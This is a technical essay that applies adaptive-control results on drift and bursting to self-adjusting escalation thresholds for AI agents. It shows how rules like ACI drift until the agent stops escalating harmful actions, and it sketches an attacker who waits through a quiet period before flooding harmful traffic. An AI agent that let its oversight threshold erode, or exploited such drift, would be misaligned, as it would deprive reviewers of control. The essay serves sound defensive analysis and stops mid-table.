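For example, the input u might be a heater's power and the output y the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. Then θ₁ is how quickly the room loses heat, and θ₂ is how strongly the heater warms it. If the power stays constant, the temperature settles where dy/dt is zero, at y = (θ₂/θ₁)u. From then on, the measurements determine only the ratio θ₂/θ₁. A room with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2 settles at the same temperature as one with θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = 10, although the second room reacts five times as fast when the power changes.

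In the general form of such problems, the measured quantity equals φᵀθ. The vector θ contains the unknown parameters, and the regressor φ contains the measured inputs that multiply them. For the room, φ is (−y, u). Persistent excitation means that there are positive numbers L and k for which, at every time t,

∫ₜᵗ⁺ᴸ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ds ≥ kI

The square matrix φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in the regressor at time s, including each entry multiplied by itself. The integral adds these matrices over a window of length L starting at t. I is the identity matrix, and k is the minimum information that each window must supply. The sign ≥ means that the left matrix minus the right one has no negative eigenvalues.

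*Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. For every vector w of length 1, the integral of (φᵀw)² over the window must be at least k. Here w is a direction in which the estimated parameters could be wrong, and φᵀw is the effect of that mistake on the measured quantity. Every possible mistake must therefore have a visible effect in every window. In the settled room, estimating both parameters too high by the same percentage has no effect.

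Inputs can vary constantly and still fail this test. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the regressor (sin t, −sin t). Its entries keep changing but always add up to zero, so an equal error in both parameters has no effect on the output. An agent's logs can have the same defect. If only accountants make large payments, the system cannot separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the person's job.

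*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) shows that, for a standard class of adaptive controllers, the condition for convergence is that the command signal contains at least as many frequencies as there are unknown parameters. A constant counts as one frequency and a sine wave as two, because a sine wave is represented mathematically as a pair of positive and negative frequencies. With N unknown parameters and only n frequencies, the parameters approach a set of dimension N − n and may never settle at one point in it. A constant input to the room supplies one frequency for two unknowns, which leaves a line of possible pairs of values, all with the same ratio. A single sine wave would be enough to find both values.

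None of this is necessary for good tracking, meaning that the plant's output follows the intended output. Annaswamy (2023), in *Lessons from Adaptive Control*, gives a short derivation for a simple estimator. Let θ̃ be the error in the parameters and e = φᵀθ̃ the visible error. The usual update changes the estimate at the rate −ηeφ, and then

d‖θ̃‖²/dt = −2ηe²

The parameter error never grows, but it stops shrinking when the visible error is zero. This happens whenever the regressor is perpendicular to the parameter error, however large that error is. Convergence to the correct parameters therefore requires persistent excitation, meaning sufficiently varied input, but tracking does not.

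Imperfect estimates are fine in many applications. Annaswamy shows an adaptive controller that stabilises an otherwise unstable aircraft despite them, and some safety proofs also do not require excitation. But the derivation assumes that the model is exactly right. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), when the model is only approximately right, the learned weights can drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded. Such drift can end in bursting, a sudden spell of instability. The more immediate problem for a safety threshold is that someone will eventually use it in a situation that the past data did not cover.

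### One threshold for two kinds of users

The accountant and the new colleague can share a rule with two parameters:

τ = a + b·c

Here c is 1 for experienced users and 0 for new ones, so new users get the threshold a and experienced users get a + b. The regressor is (1, c). After each action, the ACI rule adds η(α − m) to a and cη(α − m) to b.

Suppose the right thresholds are 0.7 for experienced users and 0.3 for new ones, and that everyone starts at 0.5, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. If all users are experienced, a and b always change by the same amount. Their sum, which is the threshold for experienced users, rises from 0.5 to 0.7, leaving a at 0.6 and b at 0.1. The miss rate is then on target and the system appears to work. But the first new user gets a threshold of 0.6, which is twice the right value and more permissive than the 0.5 the developers chose, even though no new user provided any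 evidence for the change.

The averaged information matrix shows the problem in advance. It is the average of φφᵀ over all actions, and its rows are (1, p) and (p, p), where p is the share of actions from experienced users. When p is 1, every entry is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to raising a and b by the same amount. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to raising a and lowering b by the same amount, which leaves a + b unchanged. The data contain no information about such a change, so the rule learns only a + b.

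If new users contribute 1% of actions, the eigenvalues become about 1.985 and 0.005. The condition for persistent excitation now holds, but the rule learns one direction about 400 times more slowly than the other. With η = 0.002 and the miss figures of the running example, a single threshold halves its error in 17 days. Dividing 17 days by each eigenvalue gives the times for two parameters:

| Share of actions from new users | Eigenvalues | Time to halve the error, faster direction | Time to halve the error, slower direction |
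|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 and 0 | 9 days | Never |
| 1% | 1.985 and 0.005 | 9 days | 9.5 years |
| 10% | 1.851 and 0.049 | 9 days | 1 year |
| 50% | 1.309 and 0.191 | 13 days | 3 months |

These times assume that someone records every miss and that misses depend on the threshold equally strongly in both groups.

Boyd and Sastry remark that parameters fail to converge only for very special inputs. Real traffic is rarely that special and nearly always provides some excitation, so it is more useful for a designer to ask how large k is than whether excitation is present. With 1% new users, the error in the slower direction would outlast many versions of the scoring model.

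Raising the gain for the rare users doesn't solve this. At 1%, new users produce 10 actions a day. If 2% of those are harmful and a quarter of the harmful ones get through, as they do across the company at τ = 0.5, a miss occurs about once in 20 days. A gain 400 times higher would be 0.8, so a single miss would lower the threshold by almost 0.8.

Two separate thresholds would at least stop the experienced users' data from moving the new users' threshold. The new users' threshold would stay near the 0.5 that the developers chose until data from new users arrived, which would still happen slowly. Cao and colleagues offer a more general algorithm, which identifies during operation which directions the data cover. In those directions, its estimates converge exponentially if there is no measurement noise. They also show how several estimators can cooperate when each has data on different directions.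 A branch office with many new employees could therefore supply the data on new users that the accountants' office lacks, if the same a and b suit both offices.

The regressor can also depend on what the system has already learned. Jenkins and colleagues prove that, in standard adaptive controllers, even a varied command signal does not guarantee a minimum learning speed across all starting points. Parameters that start further from their correct values may converge more slowly, so a test that starts from good settings can overestimate how fast the system learns. The dependence is more direct for a safety threshold, because τ determines which actions a reviewer sees.

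### When only escalated actions get labels

Reviewers label the actions that the agent escalates as harmful or harmless. An action that the agent carries out gets a label only if somebody later notices the damage. If those later labels never arrive, the system gets feedback only on escalated actions, a one-sided setting that learning theorists study as the "apple tasting" problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the problem to a toy example about a packaging plant, where a learner judges apples by their appearance and finds out whether one is rotten only by tasting it. Fraud detection is the paper's practical example, since a bank learns whether a transaction is fraudulent only by investigating it.

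*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) marks missing labels explicitly. The learner's history contains the true label after one kind of prediction and a star, which marks a missing label, after the other. A real log may have no such marker, and developers can easily write software that treats the lack of a complaint as proof that the action was harmless.

Counting silence as success is disastrous for the ACI rule, because misses can occur only among the actions that went ahead. If nobody labels those actions, m(t) is always 0, so the recorded miss rate stays below the target while τ rises by ηα every round. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.01, τ rises by 0.0001 a round and goes from 0.5 to 1 in 5,000 rounds. At 1,000 actions a day, the agent stops escalating almost entirely after five days. With the gentler settings used so far, α = 0.005 and η = 0.002, this takes 50 days.

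Partial reporting is enough only if the share of misses that people discover exceeds α/μ, where μ is the share of all actions that are harmful. With 20 harmful actions a day and a target of 5 recorded misses, people must discover more than a quarter of the misses. If they discover less than a quarter, recorded misses stay below the target even when every harmful action goes ahead, and τ keeps rising.

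A threshold that is too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too permissive, because reviewers label only the actions that are escalated. At τ = 0.3, they label 218 actions a day. Of these, 158 have scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and 3 of those 158 are harmful. The company can therefore work out that raising τ to 0.5 would avoid 158 escalations a day and add 3 misses. At τ = 0.7, reviewers label only 20 actions a day, all with scores of 0.7 or more, so the company cannot tell how many misses a lower threshold would prevent.

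This is a good reason to start strict, as long as the extra escalations don't tire reviewers in the way that Turan modelled.

Common design advice can create one-sided feedback without mentioning it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent could learn its approval thresholds from users, so that if a user always approves web searches, the agent starts approving them automatically. The risk is probably small for web searches, but the agent also stops receiving the user's decisions about them, so the user has no routine chance to object if they later become dangerous. The guide does recommend logging automatically approved actions, which helps if someone reads the log.

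In other systems, the missing labels are for requests the system declines. A chatbot's users can say whether an answer was wrong, but they cannot rate an answer the chatbot declined to give. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) deals with this case. An agent that refuses risky requests instead of escalating them has the same problem. Nobody finds out what would have happened if the agent had complied, so a threshold that is too strict can go uncorrected.

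### What missing labels cost

Even a well-designed learner makes more mistakes when labels are missing. *Apple Tasting* (2023) restates an early result by Helmbold and colleagues, who converted learners with full feedback into learners for one-sided feedback. If the original makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, the converted learner is expected to make at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes over T cases. For instance, with limits of 10 false alarms and 10 misses over 100,000 cases, the total limit rises from 20 to 2,010. The increase comes largely from the need to examine cases that the learner would otherwise have let through.

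A system's own statistics may not show this problem. In *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied systems that choose among several actions and record only the outcome of the chosen one. ACI kept its error rate on recorded outcomes at the target. But in one test, where the probability of choosing an action could be as low as 0.1%, ACI's nominal 90% prediction sets covered only about 42% of the outcomes that the worst-served action would have had. Similarly, a controller can track its target well with the wrong parameters. Qiao and colleagues also proved that more data does not necessarily close the gap, because the recorded cases differ systematically from the missing ones.

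Their remedy is to divide each recorded error by the probability of observing that case, so an error with a 1% chance of appearing in the records counts 100 times. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the same kind of weighting to an ACI rule for predictive bounds under budget constraints, where some true values are missing. Both methods require every relevant case to have some chance of being labeled. A plain threshold doesn't meet this requirement, because an action that scores below τ never reaches a reviewer, and weighting can't correct for a probability of zero. Only labels collected independently of τ, such as those from random checks, can supply the missing information.

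### What semi-bandit methods prove

Semi-bandit feedback falls between full and one-sided feedback. In conformal prediction, this means the learner observes the true answer only if its prediction set contains it, but always observes whether the set missed. With this kind of feedback, the agent would get full labels for escalated actions and a reliable report of every miss.

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) presents a method for this case. In the agent's terms, the threshold τ starts at its strictest value. After t actions, the method estimates what share of actions each higher threshold would miss and adds a safety margin of √(ln T / t), where T is the planned number of actions. It then raises τ to the highest value at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the target, and it never lowers τ.

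A missed answer's score is unknown in this setting, so the method substitutes the current τ. This is harmless because the method chooses only among equal or higher thresholds from then on, and those would also have missed the answer. Ignoring the misses would make the learner's estimate too optimistic, leading to more misses and an even worse estimate.

Ge and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never exceeds the best permissible value over T steps. This is stronger than ACI's guarantee, which is about the average. They also show that the total loss from excessive caution grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

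The method met its 90% target in 10,000-round tests on image classification, document retrieval and auction prices. ACI and a version without the safety margin failed in all three. However, the ACI in these tests recalculated its score distribution from the labels it happened to see, which biased it. Another rule, which moves the threshold directly after each hit or miss, as the example agent's rule does, met the target but converged more slowly. For the example agent's rule, missing details about the answers are therefore less dangerous than unreported misses.

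The proof also assumes that all cases come independently from one fixed distribution, which is hard to accept for an agent. When the vendor's new scorer made a threshold of 0.3 equivalent to the old 0.5, τ had to fall, but this method cannot lower it.

The method also needs a lot of evidence to meet a low target miss rate. For the example company, with a target of 0.5% and T = 1,000,000, the safety margin alone exceeds the target for the first 550,000 actions, so the agent would have to escalate everything for about a year and a half. A margin designed for rare events could shorten that period considerably.

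*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption that the data do not change. Its method chooses at random among K candidate thresholds, favouring those that have done well. A success reveals the true answer, and so shows how every candidate would have done. A miss implies that every more permissive candidate would have missed too. The long-run miss rate exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary chooses the cases in response to the method's behaviour.

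This guarantee needs many rounds to become useful. Its main term is proportional to √(K ln K / T), which is about 0.15 for 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, before multiplication by a constant. Yang and colleagues ran an image test of that size with a target miss rate of 0.15, so the guarantee still allows far more misses than the target after 50,000 rounds. They suspect that the bound is not tight, and the method's miss rate did approach the target in the test. It also did so when they changed the scoring function over time, whereas the method of Ge and colleagues adapted poorly.

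The assumptions differ mainly in how the data may change and who supplies the missing information:

| Method | Data | Information about cases let through | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI (Gibbs and Candès) | Any sequence | A report of every miss | The average miss rate approaches the target |
| Ge and colleagues | Independent cases from one fixed distribution | A report of every miss | τ probably never exceeds its best permissible value |
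| Yang and colleagues | Any sequence, including an adversary's | A report of every miss | The average miss rate probably exceeds the target only by a shrinking amount |
| Qiao and colleagues | May depend on the past | A label with a known minimum probability | The error rate approaches the target for every action, even rarely chosen ones |

None of the four applies to an agent that never learns what it missed and gets labels only from the inputs it escalates. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate and harder problem. Its example is a safety monitor for language models that escalates some inputs to a human or a stronger model.

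### A checklist for the logs

A designer can check a month of logs against these conditions before letting a threshold adapt. The figures for the example agent assume that 1% of its actions come from new users.

| Check | How to do it | Example agent at τ = 0.5 | Reason not to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases get labels? | List every way a label can arrive, and mark those that need an escalation first | Reviewers label 60 actions a day; the other 940 depend on someone noticing damage | People discover less than α/μ of the misses (here 25%), or the software counts silence as success |
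| Which directions vary? | Average φφᵀ over the month and compute the eigenvalues | 1.985 and 0.005 | The scorer or the workload changes faster than the rule can halve an error in the slowest direction |
| How rare are the dangerous cases? | Count misses separately for each type of user and each serious kind of harm | About one miss in 20 days among new users | Fewer than about 25 misses occur in the time available for learning |

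The figure of 25 is a rule of thumb. A count that averages 25 typically varies by about 5, or 20%, through chance, which is just precise enough to tell a moderate change in the miss rate from noise. New users in the example would need about 500 days to produce that many misses. A clean record is weak evidence too, because 300 actions without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of 1%.

A rule that passes the first and third checks at its starting threshold may run short of evidence if the threshold rises, so both checks are worth repeating at the highest threshold the rule could reach. At τ = 0.5 the labelled actions include 15 harmful ones a day, but at 0.7 they include only 10. If only one parameter fails, such as the separate setting for new users, the designer can set it by hand and let the others adapt.

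## Predicting drift and sudden failures

A threshold that fails these checks may still work well for months. Trouble usually starts with parameter drift, in which learned parameters slowly move away from their correct values while the visible error stays small. A sudden failure, called bursting, can follow when the system next depends on those parameters being correct. For simple update rules, a designer can calculate in advance how fast the parameters will drift and roughly how much damage the drift could do.

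### An estimate that gets worse as its error shrinks

Ioannou and Sun's textbook *Robust Adaptive Control* (1996) covers such instabilities, and a standard example needs only one unknown parameter. A plant's output is y = 2u + v, where u is the input and v is an unmeasured disturbance. The identifier estimates the factor 2 as θ̂, predicts the output as θ̂u, and changes θ̂ at the rate eu, where e = y − θ̂u is the error. This is the gradient rule with a gain of 1. Now let the input and the disturbance both fade over time:

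u = (1 + t)^(−1/2)

v = (1 + t)^(−1/4) · (5/4 − 2(1 + t)^(−1/4))

Part of the disturbance cancels 2u, which leaves y = (5/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4). If the estimate starts at 1, it grows as θ̂ = (1 + t)^(1/4). This holds because θ̂u is (1 + t)^(−1/4), so e is (1/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4) and eu is (1/4)(1 + t)^(−3/4), which is the derivative of θ̂.

| Time t | Estimate θ̂ (correct value 2) | Error e |
|---|---|---|
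| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 9,999 | 10 | 0.025 |

At t = 15 the estimate is exactly right. By t = 9,999 it is five times too high, but the error is only a fifth as large as it was at t = 15. An engineer who monitored only the error would have seen it improve the whole time. If the input jumped back to 1 at that point, the identifier would predict 10 and the plant would produce about 2.1.

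The estimate drifts because the input fades faster than the disturbance. At t = 9,999, the term 2u contributes 0.02 to the output and the disturbance contributes 0.105, so the rule is mostly fitting the disturbance. Persistent excitation fails because the integral of u² over any window of fixed length shrinks towards zero. But the integral of u² from the start grows without limit, so the total amount of data is a poor guide to whether the estimate is safe.

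This disturbance was chosen to make the algebra work, and few real ones would push so consistently in one direction. But drift does require some disturbance or variation. The gradient rule moves the estimates only in the direction of the regressor, so if the regressor never changes, the estimates cannot move in directions that the data don't constrain. For example, when all the company's users were experienced, a and b rose together and the difference between them stayed at 0.5. In practice, noisy measurements and small variations in the inputs are enough to move the estimates in the unconstrained directions too.

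### From drift to a burst

Anderson linked bursting to insufficiently varied inputs in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) and returned to it in the 2005 survey. The heated room shows the mechanism. Suppose it loses heat at the rate θ₁ = 1 per hour, the heater's strength is θ₂ = 2, and the designer wants deviations from a target temperature r to shrink at the rate d = 3 per hour. The controller uses the estimates θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ to set the heater's power:

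u = ((θ̂₁ − d)y + dr) / θ̂₂

While the target stays constant, the data determine only the ratio of the two estimates. If that ratio is right, the temperature follows

dy/dt = −(dθ₂/θ̂₂)(y − r)

whatever the individual values are. The factor −dθ₂/θ̂₂ is the closed-loop pole, the rate at which a deviation grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative).

| Estimates θ̂₁, θ̂₂ | Closed-loop pole, per hour | What happens to a small deviation |
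|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (correct) | −3 | Halves in 14 minutes |
| 5, 10 | −0.6 | Halves in 69 minutes |
| 0.2, 0.4 | −15 | Halves in 3 minutes |
| −0.2, −0.4 | 15 | Doubles in 3 minutes |

In all four rows, a room at its target temperature stays there, so a steady temperature doesn't show which row applies. Suppose small disturbances slowly move the estimates from the first row towards the third. The controller reacts more aggressively to deviations, but there is hardly anything to correct. If θ̂₂ then changes sign, a deviation of 0.01 degrees grows to 10 degrees in about half an hour. A real room would fail before the sign changes, because the heater takes time to respond to the controller. With a delay of six minutes, the control becomes unstable once θ̂₂ falls below about 0.35.

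The instability ends because the large swings in temperature and power give the identifier the varied data it lacked. Both estimates return towards their correct values and the room settles down. The target is then constant again, so the drift can start over. The engineers see a long quiet period, a short period of large swings, and another quiet period, with no obvious external cause.

Anderson's 1985 remedy for bursting was to supply inputs with richer frequency content. A reviewer of that paper objected that certain algorithms from a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich do not burst. Bursts can also occur without any learning. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* shows irregular bursts in a first-order linear system whose coefficient fluctuates randomly. A sudden spike in misses is therefore weak evidence of drift unless the logs also record an earlier change in the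 threshold.

### Corrections that make the error larger

The size and timing of corrections can cause instability even when the data are adequate. In the late 1950s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised one of the earliest adaptation rules, the MIT rule. The controller multiplies a command r by an adjustable factor k, and a reference model calculates the desired output yₘ. The rule changes k at the rate −ηeyₘ. Here e is the actual output minus yₘ, and η is a positive constant that sets how quickly k adapts.

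Take a plant that obeys y″ + y′ + y = kr, a model with the same equation and k = 1, and a constant command. Small deviations of k from 1 then have the characteristic equation

s³ + s² + s + ηr² = 0

and they die out only if ηr² is less than 1. With η = 0.1, the rule works for a command of 3, but for a command of 3.5 k oscillates more and more widely. The command counts twice because it scales both the error and the correction. An operator can therefore make the system unstable without touching the adaptation gain, just by asking for a larger output.

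A smaller gain fixes this problem, but Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, showed that parameters can drift however small the gain is, even with persistently exciting signals. The drift comes from a lag between the regressor and its effect on the visible error. When the lag is between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle, the product of the regressor and the error has the wrong sign on average, so the corrections move the parameters in the wrong direction. For one parameter, the criterion multiplies the signal's energy at each frequency by the part of the response that is in step with the signal (negative for those lags), then adds up the results. Slow adaptation is stable if the sum is positive and unstable if it is negative. The proof applies near the intended operating point, to a plant that is stable when its parameters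 are fixed.

A small software mistake could create this problem in a safety threshold. Suppose the company's risk follows a weekly cycle, so the designer sets τ = a + b·sin(2πt/7), with t in days, and reviewers confirm each miss three days after the action. The update for b should multiply each miss by the sine on the day of the action. If the software uses the sine on the day of the report instead, the average product of the two sines is ½cos(6π/7), or about −0.45, so the error in b grows, and lowering η only slows the growth. The same mistake would have no effect if the delay were exactly a week, so a test that used a one-week delay would not reveal it.

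### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable if the plant's structure was known. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when the assumed structure is slightly wrong. The test plant behaved mostly like a first-order system such as the room, but it also had two fast, heavily damped modes that the controller's design ignored. The controller adjusted one gain on the command and another on the measured output.

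| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 time units |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 time units |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then unstable within 560 time units |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles for a long time, then unstable within 1,120 time units |

At 16.1 radians per time unit, the plant's response lagged by half a cycle, so corrections reinforced the error. The last two simulations are more worrying for a safety threshold because the disturbances are ordinary and the system appears to behave well for a long time. The disturbance reached both the error and the regressor. If each contains 0.1 sin 8t, their product averages 0.005, and a parameter with a gain of 1 moves by 1 every 200 time units. Halving the disturbance halves both factors, so the same movement takes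 four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues also found this inverse-square relationship and stressed that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure.

They concluded that engineers could not rely on these algorithms in practical designs. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström agreed that the failures were real but attributed them to poor excitation. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so disturbances could push the pair along a line until the feedback became unstable. A sinusoidal command can determine both if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough relative to the disturbances. For cases where the command does not meet these conditions, Åström recommended monitoring the excitation and following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

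The two explanations are compatible. Rohrs and colleagues point out that their destabilising command at 16.1 was sufficiently exciting by the usual definition, so variety alone was not enough to ensure stability. The variation also had to occur at frequencies where the simplified model was accurate. Decades later, *Rohrs' Example Revisited* (Altın and Barton, 2016) returned to the example for controllers that improve by repeating the same task.

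The same kind of failure occurs in physical machines. In *A Hammerstein-Weiner Modification of Adaptive Autopilot for Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2024), Chee, Oveissi and colleagues studied a drone autopilot whose gains kept changing after it was already flying acceptably. In earlier work, such drift had eventually made the autopilot fail. In new simulations and test flights, the adaptive autopilot followed its route better than a fixed one but developed rapid oscillations in pitch, so an operator who checked only the route would have preferred the drifting version.

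### Why a better estimator is not enough

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that replacing the gradient rule with a more sophisticated one does not, in general, prevent bursting, because bursting follows from the goal of the estimation. If an algorithm always converges to the parameter that explains clean and varied data, a small disturbance can lead it to any wrong value.

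To illustrate the proof, suppose the correct parameter is 2, the permitted range is 0 to 10, and the largest possible disturbance is 0.01. During a quiet period, the input u varies but never exceeds 0.00125, and the disturbance happens to equal 8u throughout. The output is then 2u + 8u = 10u, the same as that of an undisturbed plant with a parameter of 10. Any algorithm that would correctly identify such a plant must therefore converge to 10 here. When the input later rises to 1, the error is about 8.

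A disturbance ten times smaller doesn't help, because an input ten times smaller makes the quiet data look just the same. In general, the largest error that keeps recurring in the worst case is

(largest input) × (largest distance from the correct parameter to a permitted one) + (largest disturbance)

This formula applies only while the estimates stay in the permitted range. It assumes the worst case, in which the disturbance matches the input perfectly, so it gives the possible size of a burst but not how often bursts occur.

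Tsakalis simulated a milder version with two parameters. The simulation alternated between 85 time units of a small command with a disturbance and 15 time units of a large command without one. During each small-command phase, the estimates moved to values that made the system unstable, and each return of the large command set off a burst. Later bursts were no weaker. The estimates never left their permitted range, but that range included the unstable values.

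Tsakalis proved a similar result for plants that change slowly without disturbance. While the input is near zero, the true parameter can move across its whole range without affecting the output. An agent's threshold faces this risk if the vendor replaces the scoring model during a period with few harmful actions. The right threshold changes immediately, but the record of misses stays the same until harmful actions return.

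An adaptive system can still burst or become unstable when its input technically satisfies the excitation condition. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analysed a plant with one adjustable parameter, a constant command and a constant disturbance. Any nonzero constant is sufficiently exciting for a single parameter, yet the outcome depended on the ratio of command to disturbance. Above 1, the system settled without bursts. Between 0 and 1, bursts could occur, though España and Praly conjectured that they gradually give way to a regular oscillation. Between −1 and 0, where the disturbance is larger than the command and opposes it, they found solutions that grow without bound, as well as repeated bursts or oscillations. The drift speed was proportional to the square of the disturbance, as in the Rohrs simulations.

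These results do not rule out all adaptive control. *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves exponential stability for one type of controller without any excitation requirement. Tsakalis acknowledges that many modified controllers keep their signals bounded, but notes that they often have small average errors and large peak errors. The ACI rule has the same weakness because its guarantee covers only the average miss rate.

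### A quiet period for the example agent

ACI can drift without a disturbance, because τ rises whenever nobody records a miss. If the company has no harmful actions for 100 days, and α and η are both 0.01, escalations stop after about five days, as they did when nobody labelled the misses. The agent's behaviour doesn't change during the remaining 95 days, but τ keeps rising by 0.1 a day and reaches 10.5, more than ten times the highest possible score.

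Each miss lowers τ by only 0.0099. If harmful actions now arrive in a row, about 960 go ahead before the agent escalates even one with a score of 1. The average miss rate is then 960 out of 100,960, or 0.95%, so the agent has stayed within its 1% target throughout.

An attack that intense is unlikely, but a return to ordinary traffic, with 20 harmful actions among 1,000 a day, is worse in total. The agent then misses all 20 each day, 10 more than the target, which lowers τ by only 0.1 a day.

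| Quiet period | τ at the end | Misses before any escalation, if every action is harmful | Days without escalation, if ordinary traffic returns | Misses in those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.5 | 51 | 5 | 100 |
| 30 days | 3.5 | 253 | 25 | 500 |
| 100 days | 10.5 | 960 | 95 | 1,900 |

More generally, after Q quiet actions the number of consecutive misses before the first escalation is about

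(αQ − (1 − τ(1))/η) / (1 − α)

provided that τ has passed 1. With the gentler settings of α = 0.005 and η = 0.002, 100 quiet days raise τ to 1.5 and permit about 250 consecutive misses. The smaller gain delays the point at which escalations stop, but after that each quiet action still adds almost exactly α to the number of misses. In other words, the rule saves up unused misses and later allows the agent to spend them all at once.

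Clipping τ at 1 would remove this backlog of unused misses, but the agent would still let nearly everything through at the start of an attack.

### Whether the results apply to safety thresholds

The ACI calculation shows that one particular rule can fail after a quiet period. To extend the warning from control theory to safety thresholds in general, one needs a longer argument:

- The update rule adds up corrections, so a small, steady push accumulates.
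- For long periods, the recorded error depends very little on τ.
- Something pushes τ upwards during those periods.
- Harmful actions later arrive that the original threshold would have stopped.
- The rule then corrects τ too slowly to prevent serious harm.

ACI and the approval rule are designed to add up corrections. A system that recalculates τ from scratch using recent labels does not, but it has a similar weakness, because labels from a quiet month may fit a very permissive threshold as well as any other. The analogy is looser for refusals stored in a model's weights, where a designer cannot calculate which changes to the weights the training data leave unconstrained. Drift is still plausible there, but the formulas in this section cannot predict its speed.

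τ can drift upward even when harmful actions occur every day, because the error stops restraining it once they become rarer than the target. Suppose a better email filter cuts the example company's harmful actions from 20 a day to 4, with a target of 5 misses and η = 0.002. Even if the agent lets all 4 through, it stays under target. After roughly four months, τ passes 1, which switches off the agent's own check, and it continues to rise by 0.002 a day.

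The upward push comes from the target in ACI and from careless approvals in a rule that learns from reviewers. For a system that refuses requests, it may come from users' complaints, as in the CodeBot scenario. Not every rule has such a push. Composer's reward made it more cautious, and a rule that changes only after a recorded error would not change during a quiet period.

Harmful actions may return by chance or because someone planned it. An attacker who understands ACI could send nothing for 100 days and then send all of their harmful traffic at once. The attacker would need to control most of the harmful traffic, which is more realistic when the agent serves one small company than when it has millions of users.

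The best objection is that a wrong threshold doesn't make errors grow exponentially, as a wrong parameter does in the room. Each deviation in the room causes a larger one, but a single threshold has no unstable dynamics of its own. If τ is too high, the agent misses some or all of the harmful actions that arrive, but one miss doesn't cause the next. The number of misses can jump, but it can't exceed the number of harmful actions.

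Delayed reports weaken this objection somewhat. With η = 0.002, the gap x between τ and its balance shrinks by about 4% a day if reports are immediate. If reviewers need two weeks to confirm a miss, the gap follows

x(t + 1) = x(t) − 0.04x(t − 14)

which still settles, because the limit for a 14-day delay is a correction of about 11% a day. If the company's business triples and the mix of actions stays the same, the correction rises to 12% a day. τ then swings more and more widely until it reaches values where the agent escalates everything or nothing. As with the MIT rule, a change in the size of the input has made an unchanged gain unstable.

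The environment can also supply the missing dynamics, so a controller with a single adaptive parameter can burst if its plant is unstable without control. Sane, Bernstein and Sussman studied a controller with one adaptive gain, which must stay above a minimum to stabilise the plant. Sustained noise makes the gain grow without limit. If the designer adds leakage, a term that pulls the gain back down, the gain can fall below the minimum during a quiet period, and the plant bursts.

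Whether an agent's surroundings are unstable in this sense depends on how people react to it. Suppose that each successful fraud prompts 1.2 further attempts the next day, a number invented for illustration. At τ = 0.5 the agent lets through a quarter of attempts, so each attempt leads to 0.3 more on average and the fraud dies out. At τ = 0.7 each attempt leads to 0.6 more, and the fraud still dies out. Once τ passes 1, each leads to 1.2 more, and attempts multiply by about 38 in 20 days. The threshold could therefore drift harmlessly from 0.5 to 0.7 but become dangerous suddenly at around 0.9, above which each attempt leads to more than one other. Ordinary users who make honest mistakes would not respond like this. But users do change their behaviour with experience, as Anthropic's figures on automatic approval suggest, and they may give an agent riskier work once it stops asking for approval.

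A drifting threshold is worse than a bursting controller in one respect. When the controller bursts, the room's violent swings supply the data that correct its estimates, but a run of misses corrects the threshold only if someone reports them. With full reporting, the agent at τ = 10.5 starts escalating again after about 960 consecutive misses. If its only labels came from reviewers of escalated actions, τ would not fall at all, and the agent would keep carrying out harmful actions without escalating them.

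## Testing whether experience has weakened an agent's refusals

The calculations so far require an explicit update rule. Agents that keep notes on past tasks have no such rule for refusals, although the notes may change how readily they refuse. A designer can still test whether such an agent behaves as if τ had changed, even without being able to look up τ.

### A before-and-after test

The test needs two fixed sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless, which the agent never learns from. The designer runs both before learning starts and again at intervals. A harmful set alone would give full marks to an agent that refuses everything. The two sets together also help to explain a change. In the running example, the agent at τ = 0.5 carries out 5 of the 20 harmful actions (25%) and stops 45 of the 980 harmless ones (about 5%). Later tests could differ from these figures in several ways:

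| Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests stopped | Likely explanation |
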